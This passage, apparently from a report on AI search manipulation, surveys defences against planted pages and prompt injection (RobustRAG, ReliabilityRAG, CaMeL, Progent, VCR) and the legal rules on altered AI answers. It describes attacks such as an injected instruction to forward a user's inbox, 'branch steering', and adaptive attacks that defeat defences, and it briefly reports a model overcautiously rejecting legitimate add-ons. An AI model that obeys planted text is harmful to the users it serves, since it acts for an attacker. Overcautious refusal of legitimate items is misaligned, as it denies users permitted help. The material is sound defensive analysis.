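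## Designs that limit what one false source can do

Filters miss some planted pages, so an AI company can also limit how much one source affects the answer and what an agent may do based on that source.

### Answering from one page at a time

AI search normally gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so a single planted passage can affect how the model interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of the answers that the system then combines.

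The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose someone asks whether the Norvane, the fictional travel kettle, switches itself off when it boils dry. The true answer is no. The system retrieves ten passages, of which *k* are planted and lead to a yes. Of the honest ones, *a* lead to a no and *b* mistakenly lead to a yes. The planted passages can add at most *k* votes to the wrong side, so the right answer is certain to win if:

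a − b > k

In other words, the right answer's lead among the honest passages has to be larger than the number of planted ones.

| Planted passages | Honest votes, no to yes | Lead | Final vote, no to yes | Right answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 3 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 to 2 | 3 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 4 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 5 | 5 to 5 | No |

A system that retrieves ten passages can withstand at most four planted ones, even if the other passages are all correct. RobustRAG's measured guarantee also fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

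The researchers can check this condition for a question without trying any attacks, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows how the system works. They tested 100 multiple-choice questions about current events, each with ten Google results. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 81 percent correctly when nothing was planted. For 71 percent of the questions, no single planted passage could have changed the model's correct answer, whatever the passage contained.

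Answers in ordinary prose are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and gives the model only the common ones. With the study's settings and ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so an attacker needs two planted passages to introduce a new name. With this version, Mistral-7B answered 71 percent of short questions correctly, with a guarantee for 38 percent. When the researchers planted one passage, their attacks succeeded at most 15 percent of the time against RobustRAG, compared with up to 100 percent against an unprotected system.

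Keywords lose a lot of detail. A judge model scored biographies written from keywords at 64.8 out of 100, versus 78.4 for those from an unprotected system. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. It can't easily combine a price from one page with a safety result from another. Putting passages in small groups helps but weakens the guarantee.

Recommendations are harder to protect, because voting works best when a question has one right answer. The questions that GEO firms target usually don't have one. If eight honest pages each name a different kettle as the best and two planted pages both name the Norvane, the Norvane wins with two votes to one for each of the others.

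*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) was designed to keep more of the detail. It also answers from each page separately, but then a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those pages in full to the answering model. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. With ten pages, there are 45 pairs to check and 1,024 possible groups, which a computer can search almost instantly.

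On biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1 with this method, 61.2 with RobustRAG and 81.0 with no defence. When the lowest-ranked page contained an injected instruction, it scored 79.0 with this method, 61.4 with RobustRAG and 9.8 with no defence.

The proof behind ReliabilityRAG assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that the second model rarely misses a contradiction. That model was right only 70 percent of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples. Shen and colleagues argue that a planted page has to disagree with the honest ones to change the answer. This is true for a question about a kettle's safety switch, but a page praising Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant from the Reddit experiments, doesn't contradict a page praising a real restaurant.

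Favouring higher-ranked pages also helps only if attackers struggle to reach high positions. But in Luo and Chen's product searches, the top page was often one that the public could add to. Later work still mostly assumes that planted pages are rare. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines answers from small samples of pages, by default tests with one planted text in eight.

### Counting origins instead of pages

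Bailyn's hot tub statements appeared on at least ten websites, enough to outvote all other sources in a ten-page search. In principle, the solution is to count origins instead of pages. Suppose the manufacturer of the Norvane kettle wrote six of the ten pages about its safety switch, and the other four are honest pages reporting that the kettle doesn't switch off. The false answer wins six to four if every page gets a vote, but loses four to one if the manufacturer's six pages share one vote. The earlier condition still applies, but *k* is now the number of planted origins, and the honest lead of four is larger than one.

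Honest pages can share an origin too. If all four repeat one laboratory's report, the vote is tied one to one and the guarantee no longer holds. This is fair, because the evidence is then only one test and one seller's claim.

Many cases fall between copying and full independence. Two reporters might read the same laboratory report and notice different things in it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses a formula from survey statistics for reports that partly depend on each other:

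effective number of reports = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, each report counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all of them together count as one.

Sending more agents to read the same page adds very little evidence. Bara had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate each company's revenue. His measurements imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.81 between reports based on the same memo, which makes 32 reports worth about 1.2 independent ones. When a system treated all 32 as independent, the ranges it gave should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time but did so only 26 percent of the time.

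To use the formula, a system has to know which reports share an origin. Copied reviews can look just like independent ones, and Bara proves that no method based on the text alone can always determine how much evidence their agreement provides.

In practice, filters that look for similar text tend to detect similar wording rather than a shared origin. Bara gave one such filter four reports at a time and varied their wording and origins separately. Changing the wording changed the number of groups the filter found by 1.43 on average, while increasing the number of original memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04.

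In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) measured the downsides of catching reworded copies. They planted groups of six passages that supported the same false answer, some nearly identical and some reworded.

| Filter | Identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 100% | 0% | – |
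| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

Ten genuine pages on one topic make 45 pairs, so the last filter would wrongly match about five pairs. Rewording the planted passages also made them more persuasive. When Qwen2.5-72B received six planted passages and two that supported the right answer, it gave the false answer 22.8 percent of the time if the planted passages were reworded and 4.0 percent if they were identical.

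*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a stricter rule based on recorded origins. Two sources count as independent only if each has at least one recognised origin and they have none in common. Pages with no record can't confirm each other, however different they look. This would stop most attempts to fake agreement by planting pages, but hardly any web pages have such a record, so the system would also ignore much genuine agreement.

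A platform can use evidence beyond the text. It could count a whole network of accounts as one source when they show the signs of coordination that Tang and colleagues found, such as shared titles and bursts of posts about one client.

### Signatures and account histories

Publishers could supply some of the missing records by signing their pages. The publisher uses a secret key to create a code, called a signature, from the page's exact text, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. If newspapers and banks signed their pages, a search system could distinguish their real pages from Doppelganger's fake news sites or a cloned login page, however good the imitation looked.

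A signature doesn't show that the text is true. Germain could have put a valid signature on his hot dog ranking. If Reddit signed its threads, the signature would cover a planted comment along with the honest ones. An attacker can also copy a signed review, change the brand name and publish it unsigned on another site. The signature helps in that case only if the system trusts unsigned pages less, which would penalise the many small sites that never adopt signing.

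An account's history shows its age and what else it has posted. An attacker can't create an old account overnight but can buy one. The accounts that promoted peptides on Reddit, however, already had unrelated posts to make them look ordinary.

Even complete and honest records can't prove that sources are independent. Bara points out that two documents with different recorded origins may both depend on a third that nobody recorded. People also have a reason to hide a shared origin if a system gives independent sources more weight. Some honest people, such as a journalist with two confidential informants, can't reveal their sources. Bara suggests that cryptography might let the journalist prove that the informants are different people without naming them, but leaves this to future work.

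### When sources are few or disagree

If the vote is close or only one origin supports a claim, a system can decline to answer. RobustRAG already has the model reply "I don't know" when a passage contains nothing relevant, and leaves that passage out of the count. But a model's own decision to decline is a poor defence against planted text. Lee and Kim recorded how often five models declined questions, along with how often they were right or wrong. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

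| | Right answer | Planted answer | Declined | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 46.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Planted passages compete in an ordinary search | 34.9% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Six planted passages alongside two with the right answer | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |

(The scoring was strict, so some answers in the last column were right but worded differently.)

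In an ordinary search, all five models declined to answer less often after the researchers planted passages, presumably because the passages supplied an answer where there had been none. When the search results were guaranteed to include the right answer too, four of the five declined more often than with nothing planted. A model that declines only when it detects a conflict won't decline in a data void, where no other source contradicts the planted passages.

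A rule based on origins would work better there. The system could state a claim as fact only if at least two independent origins support it, and otherwise say who made the claim. ChatGPT eventually handled Germain's hot dog ranking roughly this way. Refusing to repeat single-source claims at all would often be wrong, because many true facts, such as a village museum's opening hours, have only one source.

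If sources disagree, the answer can group their claims by origin. For example, it could read, "The manufacturer claims on six pages that the kettle switches off, but one laboratory found that it doesn't." This shows the reader the most important fact, that the six pages have the same author, but it makes the answer longer and less convenient.

Attackers can exploit caution too. A seller who can't win the vote may be able to force a tie, so that the system withholds an accurate warning about their product. Caution can also make a system useless, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected real add-ons along with fake ones in tests by Chen and colleagues.

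### CaMeL and the limits of a fixed plan

Voting can reduce the effect of injected instructions as well as false evidence, but an agent with access to email or payments needs a stronger barrier. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, extends an earlier idea by the programmer Simon Willison, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes these parts:

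| Part | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request | Writes a short program for the whole task |
| Reading model | Web pages, emails and other untrusted text | Extracts values, such as a product name, but can't use tools |
| Interpreter | The program and the extracted values | Runs each step and labels every value with its source and who may read it |
| Policy check | Each requested action, with the labels | Allows or denies the action |

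Suppose a user asks an agent to find the safest travel kettle and email its name to her sister. The planning model writes a program that searches, has the reading model extract a name, and sends that name to the sister's address. If a planted page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the reading model may be fooled, but it cannot send an email or add a step to the program.

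The planted page can still make the reading model extract "Norvane". The interpreter, working as designed, then sends that wrong name to the intended recipient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that in this kind of design, an injection can't add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent emails someone's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

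If the user only wants a summary of web pages, CaMeL would protect their files and accounts, but the summary could still present a false safety test as true. CaMeL labels each value with the page it came from, and a policy could use that label to block an action, but the label doesn't show whether the page is accurate.

A fixed plan can also contain choices. If the user tells the agent to buy the kettle only if it passed a safety test, a false report that it passed triggers the purchase. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker picks a path that the planner had already approved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and finds the same limit. Untrusted text can still influence which planned path the agents take, but it can't create a new one.

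*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with similar defences. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents, an undefended agent completed 84 percent of tasks. CaMeL completed 77 percent and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, but no attacks of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded.

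An agent that plans everything in advance is also less flexible. It has trouble with a task whose steps are on a web page it hasn't read yet, such as following a repair guide. Open-ended research poses some of the same difficulty, since a researcher often decides what to look for next after reading the first results.

### Actions based on unverified pages

A simpler defence leaves the agent unchanged and checks what it tries to do. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970s computer security rule under which a program that has read untrusted data may not authorise an important action by itself. Under this rule, an AI search agent that has read a stranger's web page could still write a summary or put a kettle in a shopping basket, but it could not pay, send private files or install software until the user or another trusted source approved.

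With this rule, an agent fooled by the fake OpenClaw add-ons could still recommend one but couldn't install it without approval.

One system of this type, Progent, checks every tool call against fixed rules about what the agent may do. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack they then designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but they tried only one such attack, on one weak model. In earlier work, researchers designed attacks for each of 12 other defences and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the 12 had looked nearly perfect on standard tests.

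User approval can fail because someone who has just read a false recommendation will probably approve the purchase, and someone who gets 50 requests a day may stop reading them. A request would be more useful if it included the evidence, for example that the only support for this add-on is three pages created last week. The rule also relies on the system correctly identifying untrusted content. Most of these designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, so an instruction that the user unknowingly pastes from a web page counts as the user's own.

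### Tracing and correcting an answer

When a planted page changes an answer, the company needs a record to trace what happened. A useful log would contain the search queries, the exact text that each search returned, the time, the passages that reached the model and the final answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats tracing as a separate stage of defence, after retrieval, ranking and writing.

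Staff can use the log to trace a bad answer to the page behind it, and to find every other answer, stored note and report that used that page. With such a log, DuckDuckGo could have looked up the other questions whose answers drew on the WKNA49 article about Trump's death, besides fixing the answer in the screenshot.

False claims are easier to trace in a system that answers from each page separately and then takes a vote than in one that reads all the pages together. The first system's log already lists which pages supported the false claim, so staff can remove a page and recount the votes. When the system reads the pages together, staff have to run the model again without the page, and the new answer may differ for reasons unrelated to that page.

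Such logs would contain people's questions about their health, money and relationships, along with everything the system read to answer them. A company could delete the logs after a few months, but then it couldn't trace a planted page discovered later. Correcting the stored answer also doesn't reach a user who has already bought the kettle, unless the company can contact them.

### Rewarding checkable facts

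None of these defences changes sellers' incentives to manipulate answers. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) tried to do so in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*. In their simulation, sellers rewrote pages over five rounds to get more citations, and the search system adapted its defence after each round. With an ordinary warning in the prompt, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims and the answers got worse.

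Their alternative, VCR, compares each page with its earlier version. It counts the facts that the new version makes more prominent and that the old version supports. For a page about earbuds, an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud would earn credit, while "industry-leading" would not. The system subtracts the credit from a suspicion score:

new score = suspicion − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × number of facts)

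λ sets the strength of the reward, and the cap stops a seller from earning unlimited credit by adding facts. The system then puts pages with lower scores first but removes none of them.

In the shopping test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewritten pages were 2.2 percent more visible than the originals under VCR. Removing suspicious pages made the rewritten pages 50.8 percent less visible, which would also hurt honest sellers. A judge model rated the pages written under VCR as slightly more factual, at 0.82 out of 1 compared with 0.78 to 0.79 under the other defences.

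The main summary score is less convincing. It adds the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removed to the change from the original visibility. If *g₀* is the visibility of the original pages, *gₐ* that of the rewritten pages without a defence and *g_d* that with one, the sum is:

(gₐ − g_d)/gₐ + (g_d − g₀)/g₀ = g_d/g₀ − g_d/gₐ

This can be positive only if *gₐ* is larger than *g₀*, meaning that rewriting would have increased visibility even with no defence. The published averages imply an increase of about 19 percent in the VCR runs and about 1 percent or less in the others. VCR's high score therefore partly reflects sellers writing pages that the model made more visible. That may be a good outcome, but it doesn't show that VCR defends better against the same pages.

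VCR also checks a page only against its own earlier version. If the Norvane's first page included the false safety test, a rewrite that moved the test to the top would earn credit. A new page has no earlier version, so it earns no credit and gets only the suspicion score. The researchers tried checking against outside pages instead, but many false claims escaped detection when sellers created pages to support them. When the researchers told sellers how the rule worked, VCR did worse, but still better than a warning.

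### What AI companies are known to use

No AI search company is publicly known to use RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, CaMeL or VCR in its search product. Companies could be using something similar without announcing it, since they disclose little about how they weigh pages that disagree.

Limits on actions are the main exception. For example, ChatGPT pauses before it completes a restaurant booking, whether or not the agent has read anything suspicious. Users of ChatGPT's deep research can also choose which websites it reads, which leaves them to judge the sources. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version of FIDES, a system that labels data much as CaMeL does. That version treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

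## Rules and responsibility for altered answers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to protect their answers, but laws and platform rules also limit what sellers, agencies and search services may do. Suppose the Norvane's manufacturer pays an agency to describe the safety test that never took place. The agency posts the description on a public forum, and an AI answer repeats it to a shopper. Five parties had a part in this:

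| Party | Its part | Rules that may apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Paid for the false claim | Advertising and consumer law | Outsiders rarely see the payment |
| Agency | Wrote and placed it | Often the same laws | It may be abroad or post from other people's accounts |
| Forum | Hosted it | In many countries, a duty to act on reports of illegal text | The post looks like honest advice |
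| Search supplier | Returned the page | Its own spam policy, plus legal duties for the largest services | The shopper may not know who the supplier is |
| AI company | Wrote the answer | Defamation and perhaps consumer law | Courts haven't settled whether the answer is its own statement |

The manufacturer is most to blame because it knew the claim was false and profits from it. But the AI company is easier to find, and only it can correct the answer.

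### Google's spam policy

Google used to define search spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly". The current definition also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The addition closes a possible gap, because a planted page can influence an answer without ranking highly.

Google added the new wording on May 15, 2026, and describes it in *Latest documentation updates* as a clarification that its spam policies apply to all of Google Search. According to Ticong, Google also said it was already enforcing these rules.

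Several practices on Google's list match known ways of changing AI answers, including hidden white text, spam in forum threads and fake customer-support details like those in Dark Sourcery. It is less clear whether Google's rules cover praise that an agency places on other companies' websites. Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly so the content can benefit from the site's ranking. One of its examples is a sponsored review that the writer also distributes to other sites. But the policy exempts forums, as well as advertorials that a publication runs for its own readers.

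Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from results, but it can't fine the manufacturer, and its policy doesn't bind other search engines. Google has also softened the site reputation policy in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Since August 28, its reviewers no longer penalise offending pages there, though Google may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site. Google probably made this change because the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 into whether the policy unfairly demoted news publishers. European rules therefore place conflicting demands on Google, since they also require large search engines to deal with manipulation.

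Little public evidence shows how Google enforces the AI wording. Google started a spam update in June, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) reports that the company hadn't explained how it would police AI answers. In October, some search marketers noticed more manual actions, which are penalties from human reviewers (Schwartz, 2026, *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*). Later that month, Google extended its guidelines to a new category of spam on user-generated sites (Montti, 2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*). An increase in penalties wouldn't show how many planted claims had disappeared from AI answers.

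Lily Ray found evidence that Google may have acted against self-promotional "best" lists before the May wording. Search Engine Land reports that several well-known software and business brands lost 30 to 50 percent of their search visibility within weeks at the start of 2026. The losses were concentrated in sections of their sites that often held dozens or hundreds of "best" lists, most of which put the publisher first. Google hadn't confirmed any update, so the cause is uncertain. If Google did act against the lists, the timing would support its claim that the May wording only clarified existing rules. Ray expected the losses to carry over to ChatGPT too, because she thinks it probably uses Google's results.

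### China's campaign against malicious GEO

In August 2024, Chinese regulators issued a guide to enforcing the rule that readers must be able to recognise advertising. According to the Chinese newsletter Datayuan, the guide requires prominent labels on AI-generated advertisements.

A label helps someone who opens the article, but an AI search answer may omit it, either because the model received a snippet without the label or because it left the label out of its summary. A seller could therefore label the article as the rule requires and still reach readers through an answer that looks independent.

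On April 30, 2026, six weeks after the Apollo-9 broadcast, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a four-month campaign against harmful AI content. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that officials would also check whether AI models were properly registered and had safety reviews. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that this was the second such campaign in two years and that the regulator had widened it to include data poisoning.

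GMT8 Press has published an English text of what appears to be the regulator's notice. It lists three forms of AI data poisoning: tampering with training data, forging authoritative data and using GEO for malicious marketing. The notice also has a separate heading for problems with training data, so the regulator seems to use "poisoning" in a broad sense that also covers pages a model looks up but isn't trained on.

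The Ministry of State Security has also warned that GEO content can turn into a model's "standard answer" through repeated learning, and that foreign forces could exploit the trade. But the Apollo-9 articles almost certainly influenced answers through search rather than training, and inspecting a company's training data wouldn't reveal a page that its model retrieved during a search.

A campaign like this tightens enforcement for a time without creating a new law, and the network that Tang and colleagues tracked kept publishing throughout the campaign.

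### Undisclosed promotion in the EU and the US

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans sellers from promoting a product through paid editorial content without disclosing the payment. It also bans fake consumer reviews. Search services must disclose advertisements and any payment for a higher product ranking. But a seller who hires a GEO agency pays the agency, not the search service, so the search service has nothing to disclose.

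The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission put Google Search and Bing in this category in 2023. Both must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections, and consider how deliberate manipulation of their service contributes to those risks. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to some data. These duties apply more clearly to a false health campaign than to a false kettle test, and they don't make a search engine liable for every wrong answer.

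The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that readers wouldn't expect and that would affect their trust. Two clients of one agency who praise each other's products as part of a deal would probably have to disclose it. The Guides also warn that advertising agencies and reputation-management companies can be liable for deceptive endorsements they help create.

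The Guides only interpret the law, but an FTC rule in force since October 2024 allows fines for fake reviews and testimonials, including those from people who don't exist. The rule mostly exempts websites that only host reviews. Under both systems, the seller and often the agency face a clear legal risk if someone can prove what they did, while an AI company that repeats the praise without knowing about the payment faces much less risk.

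### Whose statement an AI summary is

The Munich Regional Court in Germany has gone furthest in treating an AI summary as the company's own words. Its ruling, reported in June 2026, concerned AI Overviews that had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

Google argued that German case law on search engines and autocomplete should protect it, according to Search Engine Land. Under that law, a search engine that only passes on other people's text is liable if it fails to act after being told about an obvious violation, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS 2026). The judges rejected Google's argument because an Overview evaluates several pages and produces a new statement in its own structure. They also reasoned that Google "alone has influence" over the AI service and its algorithms (translation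 quoted by PC Gamer).

The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80 percent of the legal costs, DW reports. Google faces fines of up to about $285,000 if it disobeys. But the order is a temporary injunction from a lower court, and Google has said it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Stanciuc points out that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it holds (*Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026).

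*Nobody needs AI to search the Internet* reports that the claims about the publishers didn't appear in the search results, so the Overview had added them and nobody had planted them. If an Overview accurately repeats a lie from a forum, Google can at least argue that the lie is someone else's. The court's reasoning might cover that case too, since the judges relied on Google's rewriting and its control of the system. That reasoning would be harder to apply to an answer that attributes the claim, such as "the manufacturer reports that the kettle passed a safety test".

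In the United States, Section 230, a provision from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Reddit when a user plants a comment. It doesn't protect a company that helped to create the information, so it may not cover AI summaries, which mix other people's claims with the model's wording. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said that it shouldn't cover generative AI. A 2023 Senate bill would have explicitly removed the protection for generative AI, but it didn't pass.

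In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if readers believed a false AI summary that carried no warning.

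The European Commission withdrew its proposal for AI-specific liability rules in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not damage to a reputation or money wasted on a bad product. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already give the provider the responsibilities of a content producer, so regulators can act against the AI company as well as the GEO firm.

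### Arguments over publisher-style liability

Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that an Overview is complete in itself and contains no sign that it might be unreliable. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, the court added that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to verify every statement. The court is right about how people behave, since readers rarely open the sources.

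Companies also invoke free speech. In 2025 one chatbot maker argued that the US First Amendment should protect AI output as "pure speech". The Munich court instead saw the Overviews mainly as part of Google's business and decided that the publishers' interest in removing false claims mattered more. It noted that people can search the web without AI summaries, so restricting a summary doesn't block access to the underlying pages.

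The better argument for the companies is that Google can't have people check billions of answers, and a company that risks a lawsuit over each one might stop answering questions about businesses and people. It might also give in to every complaint, including complaints about true warnings. The stock-advisory firm in the tests by Tang and colleagues, for example, would presumably welcome a quick way to remove answers that mention its penalties.

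Planted text also deceives the AI company, at least the first time. It seems fair to hold a company responsible for a false claim its own model invented, and for a planted claim it keeps repeating after someone has shown it the evidence. This would be close to the existing rule for search results. But it would do little for the first victims, and it would work only if someone noticed the claim and could prove that the system made it.

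### Getting an answer corrected

A person or company harmed by an altered answer can complain to several parties, but none of them can remove every copy of the claim.

| Request | Who can grant it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the planted text | Its author or the site that hosts it | Stored copies, reposts and anything a model learned from it |
| Remove or demote the page | A search company | The page itself and its place in other search engines |
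| Stop making the statement | The AI company | The page, and the same claim in other AI tools |

Deleting the page works best when it is the only source and the system runs a new search for each answer. Even then, the deletion can take time to have an effect, as it did with the Cactus articles. In the Munich case, no page contained the false claims, so deleting one wouldn't have helped, and the publishers needed an order against Google.

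Anyone can report a site to Google for spam, and since April 2026 a report can lead to a manual action. Google may send the exact text of the report to the site's owner, but without other identifying information, according to Search Engine Roundtable. A small company that describes its own case in detail could still reveal who it is. Google can also demote a whole site after many valid defamation complaints or court-ordered removals, which is more useful against a site that smears many people than against a single false post.

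The owner of a site that Google penalises has clearer rights than a person whom an AI answer misdescribes. Google notifies the owner and accepts requests for reconsideration, and in Europe some disputes over the site reputation policy can go to mediation. Google's spam policy describes no comparable appeal for the misdescribed person. In the EU, a person can ask an AI company to correct inaccurate personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, but a company can't use that right to correct facts about itself.

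Altered answers are also hard to prove because answers vary, which is why OpenAI closed the Dark Sourcery report. A screenshot with the date, the exact question and the links is better evidence than a description, but it doesn't show which passages the model read.

Most of the manipulation measured so far is undeserved praise, which doesn't defame competitors because it contains no false statement about them. US law does let competitors sue for false advertising, so an honest kettle maker whose product drops out of the answer could sue the Norvane's manufacturer. But it would first have to learn that the answer had changed and trace the forum post to the company that paid for it.
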